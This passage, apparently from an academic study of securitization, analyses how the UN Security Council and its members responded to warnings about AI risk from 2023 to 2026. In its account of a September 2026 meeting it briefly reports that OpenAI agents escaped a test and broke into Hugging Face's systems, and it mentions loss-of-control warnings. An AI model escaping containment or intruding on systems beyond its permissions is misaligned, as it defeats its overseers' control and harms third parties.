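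Much of the rest of his briefing was gentler. He complained that researchers applied AI to education and health care but rarely to biodiversity, climate or peace. He described his group's system for finding common features among UNESCO's World Heritage Sites. He said that the AI systems of 2023 had no real understanding and were "not truly intelligent", and that chatbots should not use the word "I" because they had no self. He therefore concluded that people should never let AI make life-and-death decisions, negotiate treaties or control weapons without adequate human oversight. He wanted humans always to make the final decision on nuclear weapons.

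Zeng said in the same speech that AI is not intelligent and that it could kill everybody. He argued that AI does not need understanding to be dangerous in the near term. He said people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that such a system would not even know what life and death are. For the long term, he argued that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades.

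Some signatories of the May statement would have recognised the familiar long-term argument. The near-term argument has a gap, because Zeng did not explain how manipulation by a system without understanding would kill every human being, rather than lead to fraud, hatred or even war. He had perhaps ten minutes to speak, and the closest he came to an explanation was an earlier remark that AI negotiating for governments might amplify deception and distrust until the risks became catastrophic.

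Zeng said he was giving a personal view, but he also had official connections. The author's note to his June article, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), lists him as a member of a Chinese national committee on AI governance. According to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, he also co-directed a China-UK research centre on AI ethics, which may help explain why the British invited him. He had signed the extinction statement in May with two Tsinghua University researchers, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

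Zeng asked the Council to consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security. He thought experts would find it easier than diplomats to agree on scientific questions, and could then help members decide. The Council already had working groups on subjects such as peacekeeping and children in armed conflict, so this was an ordinary request. Because Zeng warned of extinction but asked only for a working group, he made half of a securitizing move. He told members he was "quite sure" that they could not solve the problem that day. No later speaker took up his proposal, though China's ambassador suggested that the Council study AI's effects in conflicts.

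### Hearing about the danger from the company

Guterres had just told the Council that the creators of generative AI were warning of existential risks. The next speaker, Clark of Anthropic, was one of those creators but gave no such warning. A professor did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier, so the company was not avoiding the subject.

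The subject of the meeting explains some of this, since the British had asked about international peace and security, and biological weapons fit that better than superintelligence does. Clark also cared more than most of his colleagues about corporate power. I suspect the setting mattered too, because an executive who tells the Security Council that his company's product might kill everyone, unlike a professor who gives the same warning, should expect a government to ask why he is still making it or to propose stopping him.

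In the theory's terms, Anthropic resembles a functional actor, like the polluting industry in the 1998 book, except that Anthropic itself described to the Council the risks it helps create.

That gave the Council a well-informed witness with an interest in the outcome. Clark told governments not to rely on companies like his, and people are usually more believable when they speak against their own interest. But the testing he proposed would have cost Anthropic little, since the company already presented itself as the one that took safety seriously and could afford to be tested. ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press report, includes the sceptics' argument that regulation could benefit the wealthy early leaders because smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

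Clark himself warned that if governments could not test AI systems independently, the result would be "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulators. Sceptics feared instead that the rules would serve the companies' interests. Clark seems right that a regulator who depends on a company's own account is easily influenced. The same concern applies to his briefing, since the Council had no way to check what he was telling it.

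The Council heard from company heads again on 23 September 2026, when France held the presidency. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei now named two major risks, misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He again asked for common standards and testing, and added calls for ways to verify states' commitments and for an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons.

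At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio acknowledged the suspicion that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), he answered that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. That is a much better answer than anyone could have given in 2023, when the companies held most of the evidence. Bengio also criticised the companies more harshly than Clark had, saying that they admitted to catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions", and that they could slow down if they chose to.

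Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected to fear-based narratives about AI even though his company had been the victim of the attack. He thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI, and he recommended wider use of open-source tools. Hugging Face's business is hosting such tools, so his advice deserves the same caution as Clark's.

### Was Britain the securitizing actor?

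Britain has a better claim than any UN organ to have started the Council's discussion of AI, because it chose the subject, wrote the questions and invited the experts. The choice of forum was arguably also a securitizing move in Wæver's sense, because Britain called AI a security matter by placing it under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security".

The same argument would lead to wrong conclusions about other Council meetings. The Council regularly holds meetings on broad themes that lead to no emergency measures, and in the same month the British brought it a debate on sexual violence in war. Britain still had to meet both parts of the actor test.

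In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly mentioned "the risks to humanity" once, in a sentence about working with companies to "capture the gains". He was worried about nuclear deterrence, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction. He wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and he promoted the autumn summit. He ended with Brutus's line in *Julius Caesar* about a tide that "leads to fortune", which stresses opportunity more than danger. The government had reasons to sound hopeful. In its press release that day, it ranked Britain third in the world in AI and put the industry's workforce at more than 50,000.

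British officials had come closer in May to saying that AI threatens human survival. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by the UK government and the three laboratory heads, said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". It came out six days before the extinction statement and did not attribute the phrase to worried experts. But the phrase was only one item in a list of topics, and the measures they discussed were voluntary steps by the laboratories and international cooperation.

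Guterres had gone further than this in his own voice on 12 June, when he spoke of a monster nobody could control. Britain's government and parliament, unlike Guterres, could have restricted AI companies by law, but Britain "deliberately adopted an agile response" instead. So Britain fits the actor test no better than Guterres does, and does somewhat worse on the survival claim.

The British tone was more urgent when the Council met on AI in September 2025. Lammy said that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that no aspect of life, war or peace would escape. He told members that the "only one way forward" was resilience, by which he meant learning to use AI and building it safely into society.

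## Did the members of the Security Council accept AI as a threat to peace?

Britain chose the subject of the July 2023 meeting, but the other members could judge for themselves how dangerous AI was. A government can accept that AI is risky, like medicines and aircraft, and leave it to its regulators. If it also accepts that AI threatens international peace, it gives the Council a reason to be involved. The signatories of the extinction warnings went further and claimed that AI endangered human survival. A diplomat who expects terrorists to use AI accepts a threat to peace, but may doubt that AI could end humanity.

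### What the members said on 18 July 2023

The Security Council's verbatim record contains all fifteen national statements in full and is more reliable than the UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. In the summary, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, notes "credible evidence" that AI poses a real risk. In the record, he describes what states should do "in the event that" such evidence emerges. The summary also omits Brazil's warning against securitizing AI too much.

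| Member | Danger to human existence or civilisation? | A matter for the Council? | Action wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Attributed to people who were "more alarmist" | Yes, in monitoring risks | Updated rules, standards for how states behave |
| Brazil | No, but linking AI to nuclear weapons would risk "our common future" | Partly; the General Assembly is better suited | Human control of weapons, norms on autonomous weapons |
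| China | No, but mentioned risks "beyond human control" | Yes, to study AI in conflicts | Principles agreed through the UN, an ability to pause AI, no exclusive clubs |
| Ecuador | Yes, an "existential challenge" from the automation of war | Yes | A binding international framework |
| France | No | Did not say; looked to the UN as a whole | Rules for autonomous weapons, standards through UN talks |
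| Gabon | No | Did not say; looked to the UN as a whole | A UN regulatory framework with controls |
| Ghana | No, but mentioned risks to "our common humanity" | Partly; not the Council's alone | Principles for peaceful use, voluntary notices about military AI |
| Japan | No | Yes, mainly as a tool for its work | Human-centred AI, rules on autonomous weapons |
| Malta | No | Yes, in anticipating threats | A global agreement on standards, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
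| Mozambique | Yes, as a possibility that needed evidence | Did not say | A treaty if the evidence emerged, shared technology |
| Russia | No | Doubtful | Years of expert study, no supranational oversight |
| Switzerland | No | Yes, guided by the General Assembly on the law | A common framework, limits on autonomous weapons |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Did not say directly | Agreed rules soon, but light regulation |
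| United Kingdom | No, beyond one reference to "risks to humanity" | Yes | International cooperation, a summit |
| United States | No | Yes, where governments or groups misuse AI | Voluntary guidelines, a declaration on military AI |

All fifteen speakers accepted that AI carries risks. Even Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy, the most sceptical speaker, wanted developers to assess the risks regularly and minimise them.

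Fourteen of the fifteen members also connected AI with peace and security, at least by implication. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, was among the firmest, saying that misuse by terrorists or extremists "will pose a significant threat". Gabon's representative said that AI could be "a genuine threat to international peace and security" without proper regulation or control. France's ambassador cited current disinformation campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali and around Russia's war against Ukraine.

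These speakers mostly meant that AI would make familiar dangers worse. The Council had dealt with terrorism and wartime propaganda for decades, so a member could agree with them without wanting a new kind of response. Several members were equally interested in what AI could do for peace. Switzerland was developing an AI tool for the UN's crisis centre. Ghana's representative said that AI used to gauge Libyans' reactions to policies had helped improve Libya's place in a 2022 peace index, though that seems a large effect to attribute to one piece of software.

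No member said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, although Yi Zeng had told them before the national statements that, in his own view, it might. Only Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, quoted him, and she chose his remark that AI should never pretend to be human. Diplomats usually bring prepared speeches, so their silence does not show that they rejected his warning. But the Center for AI Safety had published its statement seven weeks earlier, and the British concept note had mentioned experts' fears for humanity, so members had time to prepare an answer and apparently saw no need for one.

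### Ecuador, Mozambique and Albania

Ecuador's ambassador came closest to accepting that AI threatens survival. He said AI researchers were discussing the problem of alignment, which he described as how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He said Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had asked themselves the same question, and he called it "the challenge that lies ahead of us today".

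Ecuador's representative used the word "existential" for a narrower issue, the "robotization of conflicts", meaning wars in which machines do more of the fighting. He said the Council could not neglect it. He mainly called for a legally binding framework, because he thought ethical principles were necessary but not enough, and he wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that people could not adequately control. Ecuador therefore combined a claim about survival with a call for a treaty, which is an ordinary measure on the strict standard.

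Gonçalves said AI might be advancing too fast to remain safely controllable, and that concern about this was "warranted". Some models, he said, already had abilities their creators could not understand or control, and catastrophe was possible. He reminded members of the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a spell he can't stop. He also said AI models had become "self-programming machines" in a loop of self-improvement, which greatly overstated what the systems of 2023 could do.

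Even so, he asked for an intergovernmental treaty only if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. This was a sensible compromise for a government that could not judge the matter itself, but he did not say what would count as evidence or who would decide. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body left the same questions open a year later when it named conditions that might justify an AI agency.

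Albania's ambassador distanced himself from warnings of risks to civilisation, which he attributed to "more alarmist" people. But he also said that the speed of AI's development "raises serious questions, and rightly", partly because even its designers often do not understand how it reaches its results. He devoted most of his speech to discrimination, deepfakes and governments that use technology to interfere in other countries' elections.

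Five months later Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal Council meeting on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). The choice of subject is better evidence of Albania's priorities than the country's one sentence about civilisation.

### Brazil, Russia and Ghana on the choice of forum

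Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, began by reading a paragraph about AI and global security, then said that ChatGPT had written it. He said it contained "conceptual imprecisions" but thought it showed how sophisticated the technology had become. He also said that people did not know what they did not know about AI, so the discussion should begin with humility.

He then argued that it was premature to see AI mainly as a security issue. Developers had built it mostly for civilian use, and its largest effects would probably come from peaceful applications. He said the Council should be ready to respond to incidents, but members should be careful "not to overly securitize the topic by concentrating discussions in this Chamber". He thought the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the best place for long-term discussion.

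França Danese's argument resembles Wæver's case for keeping issues in ordinary politics. But he also wanted the Council to issue "a very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction, and he was alarmed by reports that AI could help design new poisons in hours. He accepted that some uses of AI threaten peace but objected to making the Council responsible for all uses.

Russia's objection was broader. Polyanskiy said the choice of the Council as a venue was "not obvious". He thought the British concept note gave no concrete reason to link AI with peace and security and only listed technological trends that could apply to any subject. He wanted experts in existing specialised forums to establish the nature and scale of the risks first, which he thought would probably take years.

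Like his Brazilian colleague, Polyanskiy had consulted a chatbot. He had asked it whether AI was a threat to international peace and security, and he read out its reply. The reply listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats, and also said that AI could do good. Polyanskiy then called attempts to establish a general connection between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial", and joked that AI agreed with him. But the reply is better evidence for the opposite view, since it listed much the same dangers as the other members had.

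He had a better point about the concept note. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and if the Council took up everything that affects war, its agenda would have no limits. But he undermined his own case by saying that the real threat came from "unscrupulous champions of AI" in Western democracies. He accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies, and Western governments of tolerating calls on social networks to kill Russians. A state using AI to deceive and provoke others sounds like a problem the Council exists to discuss.

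Russia also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI and any attempt by states to impose rules outside their own territory. But it did not oppose regulation itself. Polyanskiy complained that governments had always lagged behind private companies in regulating digital technology, and he wanted states to take the lead.

Ghana's representative took a position between these two. He feared that states would compete for military advantage through AI, and compared this with nuclear weapons, where each attempt to gain an edge had led others to cancel it out. He wanted principles to limit this competition, but said that developing them should not be "the preserve of the Security Council". He argued that all UN members had an equal stake and that AI would be hard to limit without global agreement.

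Brazil and Ghana had good reason to prefer the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, because their terms as elected members of the Security Council ended that December. This cannot explain Russia's position, because Russia is a permanent member with a veto. It may have wanted to avoid meetings like this one, at which France and others used the subject to criticise Russian disinformation.

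### China, the United States and the Emirates

Zhang Jun did not want AI to run away from people "like a wild horse", and he wanted the international community to prevent "risks beyond human control". He said developers and governments should test AI throughout its life so that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments". He also asked leading companies not to develop technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

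He might have meant that people should be able to switch off a particular system or stop a whole line of development. Either way, he asked for the ability to pause but, unlike the signatories of the March letter, did not propose a pause.

Zhang's other main concern was access. He criticised unnamed developed countries for seeking "technological hegemony", forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. He was clearly referring to the United States and some of its allies, which were then restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. He wanted each country to be able to govern AI according to its own conditions. A worldwide limit on AI development would have been hard to reconcile with this.

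The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, focused mainly on misuse. He said AI could intensify conflicts by spreading disinformation, strengthening cyberattacks and worsening human rights abuses. He also said no state should use it "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He asked governments to endorse an American declaration on military AI under which a human chain of command would remain accountable for the technology's use. He welcomed further Council discussion, including of "when and how to take action" against misuse by governments or armed groups. Heads of leading American laboratories had signed the extinction statement in May, but DeLaurentis did not mention it.

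Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates sounded more urgent. He said that AI was moving at "breakneck speed", that governments could not keep up, and that they had only a brief opportunity to agree on rules "before it is too late". He observed that major changes, including the founding of the UN, have often followed crises, and he did not want states to wait for one this time. But he also warned against overregulating AI, because emerging economies needed flexibility to innovate. This warning suggests that, despite his urgency, he did not think survival was at stake.

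### Whether the Council acted as an audience

The Council could count as an audience only if it visibly accepted or rejected a claim, but nobody asked it to decide anything on 18 July. Britain only wanted members to treat AI as relevant to their work, and even Zeng, who warned of extinction, asked only for a working group.

Most members supported Britain's more modest claim that AI affects peace and that the Council should follow it. Eight saw a definite role for the Council, counting China's interest in research and Japan's in using AI to improve the Council's work. Three had reservations and four took no position. This support fell far short of declaring AI a threat to peace, and the speeches were not a collective decision. Russia's objection alone would have been enough to stop a resolution or a presidential statement.

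No member objected when the president proposed discussing AI under the heading "Maintenance of international peace and security". This could be taken as accepting AI as a security matter, but a member could agree to the discussion without accepting that view. Polyanskiy let the meeting go ahead and then used it to argue that the subject did not belong in the Council.

The Council neither accepted nor explicitly rejected the extinction warnings. Mozambique came closest to a considered answer when it asked for evidence. Most other members did not address the question, so the Council largely missed an opportunity to consider the warnings.

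### The meeting of December 2024

The Council's second formal meeting on AI took place on 19 December 2024, under an American presidency. The UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) shows a different balance of opinion. South Korea, Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone and Slovenia had replaced the five members whose terms ended in 2023, including Brazil and Ghana.

At this meeting, Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, told members there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He said existing systems were not much more dangerous than search engines and textbooks. He asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta was distributing such models at the time.

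LeCun was talking about the AI of 2024, while the signatories had mostly been worried about future systems. He agreed that AI would eventually surpass human intellectual abilities, probably within one or two decades. He expected superintelligent systems to "do our bidding" within guardrails, which he compared to laws that nobody could break. Whether they would is the point in dispute, and he did not explain how anyone would build such guardrails. In 2026 the UN's scientific panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were still lacking.

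South Korea's ambassador told members that future threats to peace could come from people abusing AI but also "from AI being out of human control". He described a "potentially boundless threat" and said the best hope against it was "borderless cooperation". This went further than any member's statement about loss of control in 2023, except Mozambique's, and he did not make his warning conditional on evidence. The measures he listed were conferences, training, and principles for the responsible use of military AI.

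None of the first twelve members to speak used the words "existential" or "extinction". Mozambique focused on disinformation, cybercrime and the use of AI in war, and did not repeat its proposal for a conditional treaty. Ecuador's foreign minister no longer called anything existential, but she hoped that geopolitical conflict would not prevent "a new international regulatory body for the physical products that make up artificial intelligence". She mentioned this only in passing and presumably meant chips and other hardware. If so, Ecuador was suggesting the part of a nuclear-style agency that would be easiest to operate.

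Several developing countries were more worried about being left without AI than about losing control of it. Algeria's ambassador said that the gap in AI between rich and poor countries was about "sovereignty itself", and that knowledge meant "survival" as well as power. In his speech, the threat was to the independence of developing states and came from other countries' control of the technology. He also wanted a binding framework to prevent the misuse of military AI.

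Russia made a similar point. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called widening technological inequality one of the main threats connected with AI, including threats to international peace and security. He also said everybody could surely agree that "we must not allow AI to dominate human beings", which came closer to the language of the extinction warnings than Polyanskiy had in 2023. But because AI was a global issue, Nebenzia still did not regard the Council as "the appropriate platform". He accused the United States of writing rules for others and exempting itself.

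The American position had also become stronger. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and now had to deal with AI. He wanted members to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms". No government had proposed such a large role for the Council in 2023. But Blinken was one month from leaving office, and the next administration opposed centralised international governance of AI. Security Council Report's March 2026 study groups the United States with the states that have reservations about a broader Council role.

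### The open debate of September 2025

South Korea held the Council presidency in September 2025 and organised its first open debate on AI, in which states outside the Council could also speak. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. The 24 September session lasted about three hours, according to the United Nations transcript page, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and the debate continued the next day.

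The proposals were more varied than before. According to Security Council Report, Slovenia wanted the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI and the Council to put the risks on its agenda. Somalia asked for early-warning systems. Singapore thought the Council could coordinate the international response to conflicts "turbo-charged and catalysed by AI". Denmark, Guyana and Portugal were more interested in using AI for the Council's own work, such as monitoring ceasefires and sanctions or countering disinformation.

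Morocco made the most forceful suggestion, proposing that the Council consider an approach to AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups similar to resolution 1540. In that 2004 resolution, the Council ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups. An equivalent for AI would have imposed obligations without waiting for each state to sign a treaty. But Morocco was not a Council member and could not vote on the proposal. The proposal also addressed misuse by armed groups, which would be only a small part of what the signatories of the extinction warnings feared.

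Members disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Their main worries were military misuse, unequal access to AI and the lack of global rules. Developing countries also repeatedly raised the fear of being left behind, according to the Stimson Center.

Polyanskiy spoke for Russia again. According to Security Council Report, Russia questioned whether AI as a broad theme clearly fell within the Council's mandate and preferred more inclusive forums. It had taken essentially the same position in 2023 and 2024. Its opposition persisted over two years in which AI became far more capable, which suggests that it was never mainly about a lack of evidence.

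Talk of existential risk had spread only a little by then. Britain's deputy prime minister told the 2025 debate that superintelligence was "on the horizon", and South Korea had raised the risk of losing control of AI the year before. Security Council Report's survey of members' views mentions no government that asked the Council to act on a threat to human survival. The survey is about the Council's role, so it could have left out a sentence about extinction in a speech, but it probably would have included a proposal for the Council to act.

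### What the Council has adopted

As of March 2026, the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in itself, an October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments in general, drafted by Switzerland. In it, members promised to take scientific advances into account "more systematically" and agreed that advances in different fields could combine in ways that brought both promise and risks for peace.

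Earlier drafts were more practical, according to Security Council Report. They encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, and they mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Members removed these passages, along with a reference to anticipating the effects of science, leaving only a promise to take those effects into account. This matters for AI because a Council that waits for effects to appear will be of little use against a danger that might be irreversible.

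The only text Council members have produced on AI itself is a statement by four of them. Slovenia issued it with Denmark, France and Greece on 31 December 2025, as Slovenia's term ended. The four promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI", meaning they would keep it under review. According to the Stimson Center, they worded the statement carefully because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any part in governing AI.

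The Council is often slow to adopt texts, so the lack of one on AI does not necessarily mean that members dismiss the subject. It has discussed cyberattacks since 2016 and has no separate text on them either. Estonia drafted one in 2021, and members broadly supported its aims, but Estonia gave up because members disagreed about international law and did not want to interfere with talks in the General Assembly. The Council first debated small arms as a subject in 1999 and passed its first general resolution on them in 2013. This evidence suggests that the lack of a text on AI is due more to members' disagreements about the Council's role than to doubts about the danger. These disagreements would also make it hard for the Council to respond quickly if the danger became obvious.

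Members who wanted to do more therefore looked for ways to act without every member's consent. In March 2026 Security Council Report recommended an informal group of experts from Council members' delegations, which interested members could set up without a resolution. Britain had started a similar group on the protection of civilians in 2009. A group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues. It resembles the working group Zeng suggested in 2023, but it covers all new technology and its discussions do not bind the Council.

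### The open debate of November 2026

Six days later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. In September, members had heard the heads of AI companies warn of loss of control, but this debate was mostly about war. Guterres told members that they had "a special duty" to prevent competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. Xinhua reports that he called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". He also said that warring parties could not agree on peace without agreeing on what was real.

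He had stronger evidence than in 2023 that AI belonged on the Council's agenda. He described current wars as testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and said that both states and armed groups could now obtain it. By then, Polyanskiy's complaint that nobody had shown a concrete link between AI and peace was hard to defend. But countries that agreed on the danger still disagreed about what to do. The week before, about 100 countries had pushed unsuccessfully in Geneva for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

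China's ambassador, Fu Cong, acknowledged that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts. He also asked states to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Brazil had opposed too much securitization in 2023 because it wanted a more inclusive discussion. Fu's objection was closer to Zhang's that year, that rivals invoke security to keep technology from other countries. China could therefore accept that AI endangers peace while resisting controls that other governments might base on that claim.

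## Which emergency powers did the UN have, and did it use them?

The UN Charter provides two formal steps for dealing with a danger. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, but Guterres did not invoke the article over AI in 2023. Under Article 39, the Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists and may then give orders that every state must obey, but it made no such finding about AI that year. The Council's meetings on AI were thematic debates, which do not commit members to anything.

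### The Secretary-General's power to raise a matter

Article 99 of the United Nations Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion "may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". He needs no government's permission and does not have to prove that the threat is real. But the Council can hear him and decide to do nothing.

Secretaries-General have rarely used Article 99. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) counts three formal invocations before Guterres took office, over Congo in 1960, Iran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989. Other counts differ, partly because it is not always clear what qualifies as an invocation. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) says that Dag Hammarskjöld's July 1960 letter about Congo repeated the wording of Article 99 without citing it. The Council authorised a UN military operation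 the next day, probably the quickest result of any use of the article.

When Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017, Guterres wrote to the Council without invoking Article 99. His letter led to the first public briefing on Myanmar since 2009 and, that November, to a presidential statement, but members stayed divided over stronger action.

Guterres didn't send even a letter of this kind about AI. He may have had no need to, since Britain had already put the subject on the Council's programme and invited him to speak. That explains July 2023 fairly well but not the rest of the year, because a Secretary-General can invoke Article 99 over something the Council is already discussing, as Guterres did over Gaza in December.

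### The Gaza letter of 6 December 2023

The UN's note to journalists, *Letter from the Secretary-General to the President of the Security Council* (2023), announced that Guterres had invoked Article 99 for the first time since taking office in 2017. He had therefore not used it during the months of the extinction warnings, and he did not use it for AI in the last weeks of the year.

The war in Gaza was already on the agenda of the Council, which had passed a resolution on it three weeks earlier. In his letter (United Nations, 2023), Guterres mostly listed things that had already happened. Hamas and other armed groups had killed more than 1,200 people in Israel. Since then, more than 15,000 people had reportedly died in Gaza, over 40 per cent of them children. Some 80 per cent of the population had fled their homes, and only 14 of 36 hospitals were even partly working. He expected public order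 to break down completely soon, with "potentially irreversible implications for Palestinians as a whole", and said this must be avoided "at all cost". He asked for a humanitarian ceasefire.

This is much closer to a securitizing move than anything Guterres said about AI in 2023. He said a whole people was at risk, without attributing the danger to experts, and demanded an immediate halt to a war that a sovereign state was fighting. When he spoke about AI, he cited its developers for the gravest claim and asked for treaties, norms and a new UN body.

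The letter did not bring about a ceasefire. Two days later, the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding one, although thirteen members voted for it and only the United Kingdom abstained. Still, the letter helped force members to take a public position. In the theory's terms, the audience had to respond, and no one has ever required it to do so over AI.

Guterres could probably have justified using Article 99 for AI, because its threshold is low. He had warned the Council in July that people might use AI to kill on a large scale, which would very likely threaten peace. But he had less idea what the Council should do about it. He had no specific demand for members to make, comparable to a ceasefire, and he mostly wanted governments to negotiate elsewhere. Article 99 also carries weight because Secretaries-General seldom use it, and invoking it without a specific request might have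 wasted it.

### What the Council can do under Chapter VII

Article 39 opens Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter about enforcement. The Council's guide to its practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, explains that members must determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists before they can adopt enforcement measures.

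The Council then has several options:

- Under Article 40 it can call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to stop a situation from getting worse while it decides what to do.
- Under Article 41 it can order measures short of force. These are usually sanctions, but the article also mentions cutting off trade, transport and communications.
- Under Article 42 it can authorise military action.

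Chapter VII matters for securitization because it is an exception to the ordinary rules. States are normally bound only by the treaties they choose to join, and Article 2 of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Chapter VII enforcement is the UN power closest to what the Copenhagen School meant by extraordinary measures, although the exception is itself written into law.

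The Charter would not have prevented the Council from applying these powers to AI. Security Council Report describes the Charter as technology-neutral, since its rules concern effects, not particular weapons. It adds that a finding under Article 39 is more a political judgement than a legal one, which leaves members a lot of latitude. Some lawyers also cite Article 41's reference to "other means of communication" as support for measures against digital networks. On a generous reading, the Council could have ordered states to stop supplying chips to a particular developer, or called, as a provisional measure, for a pause in training the most powerful systems like the one the signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted. No member proposed such measures in 2023.

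The Council had not made an Article 39 finding on AI by March 2026, and its members did not declare a threat to the peace in their October 2024 statement on scientific developments. Governments were also cautious about cyberattacks. They had sent the Council many letters accusing one another of serious attacks, but few invoked Article 39, and they seldom asked for a meeting on the incident.

This caution has practical reasons. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation, describes the Council as designed for "identifiable actors" and "attributable conduct", and finds that what AI means for Article 39 has yet to be fully worked out. Sanctions need a target, so if an AI system escaped its developer's control and caused damage in several countries, members would have to decide whether to penalise the company, the government that had failed to regulate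 it, or nobody.

The voting rules are a greater obstacle. Under Article 27, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This rule does not cover enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures aimed at itself. The most advanced AI developers were American and Chinese, so either government could have vetoed a binding limit on them.

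### HIV, Ebola and COVID-19

The Council has nevertheless taken up non-military dangers. In January 2000, with US Vice President Al Gore in the chair, it held a meeting on AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a disease as a security issue. That July it adopted resolution 1308, which stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The resolution did not call HIV a threat to the peace or invoke Chapter VII. Its requests mainly concerned prevention training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers.

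Scholars of securitization disagree about whether this helped. The political scientist Stefan Elbe argued in 2006 that the language of security could win political attention and money for people with HIV. He also warned that it could shift the response from health workers and community groups to armies and intelligence services, encourage governments to save scarce drugs for soldiers and officials, and lead people to see those who carried the virus as the threat. Funding for AIDS grew enormously in the following years, but it is hard to say how much of the growth was due to the Council, because drug prices fell and activists campaigned hard in the same period.

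The evidence behind the security claim was also weak. In a 2006 report for the UN's AIDS programme, Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins found that people kept repeating striking claims about infection rates in African armies with little data to support them. Using the Council to draw attention to a danger may do good, but if specific claims turn out to be wrong, sceptics have a reason to dismiss the rest.

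The Council went further over Ebola. On 18 September 2014, when the outbreak in West Africa had killed more than 2,600 people, it unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which had about 130 co-sponsors. The Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak constituted "a threat to international peace and security". This is the language of Article 39, although the Council did not cite Chapter VII and imposed no penalties. It called on states to send medical staff and supplies and to lift their travel restrictions on the affected countries.

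The results were mixed. Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries the following month, despite the resolution. Much more foreign help arrived, but the United States had announced that it would send soldiers two days before the vote, so that help can't be credited to the resolution. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, set up the UN's first emergency health mission at the same time. An independent panel that reviewed the World Health Organization's performance in 2015 advised against creating a full UN mission in future health emergencies.

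Securitization may have helped in this case mainly by showing that governments agreed, which made it easier for them to spend money and send troops.

COVID-19 was a far larger emergency than Ebola, but the Council did less about it. It did not adopt resolution 2532 until 1 July 2020, when the disease had already killed about half a million people. The United States and China had spent months arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. In the resolution, the Council described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a phrase from Chapter VI, and demanded a pause in the world's armed conflicts. The severity of a danger evidently does not determine how strongly the Council responds. The rivalry between the United States and China affected its response to both COVID-19 and AI, but had little effect on its response to Ebola.

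### Climate change

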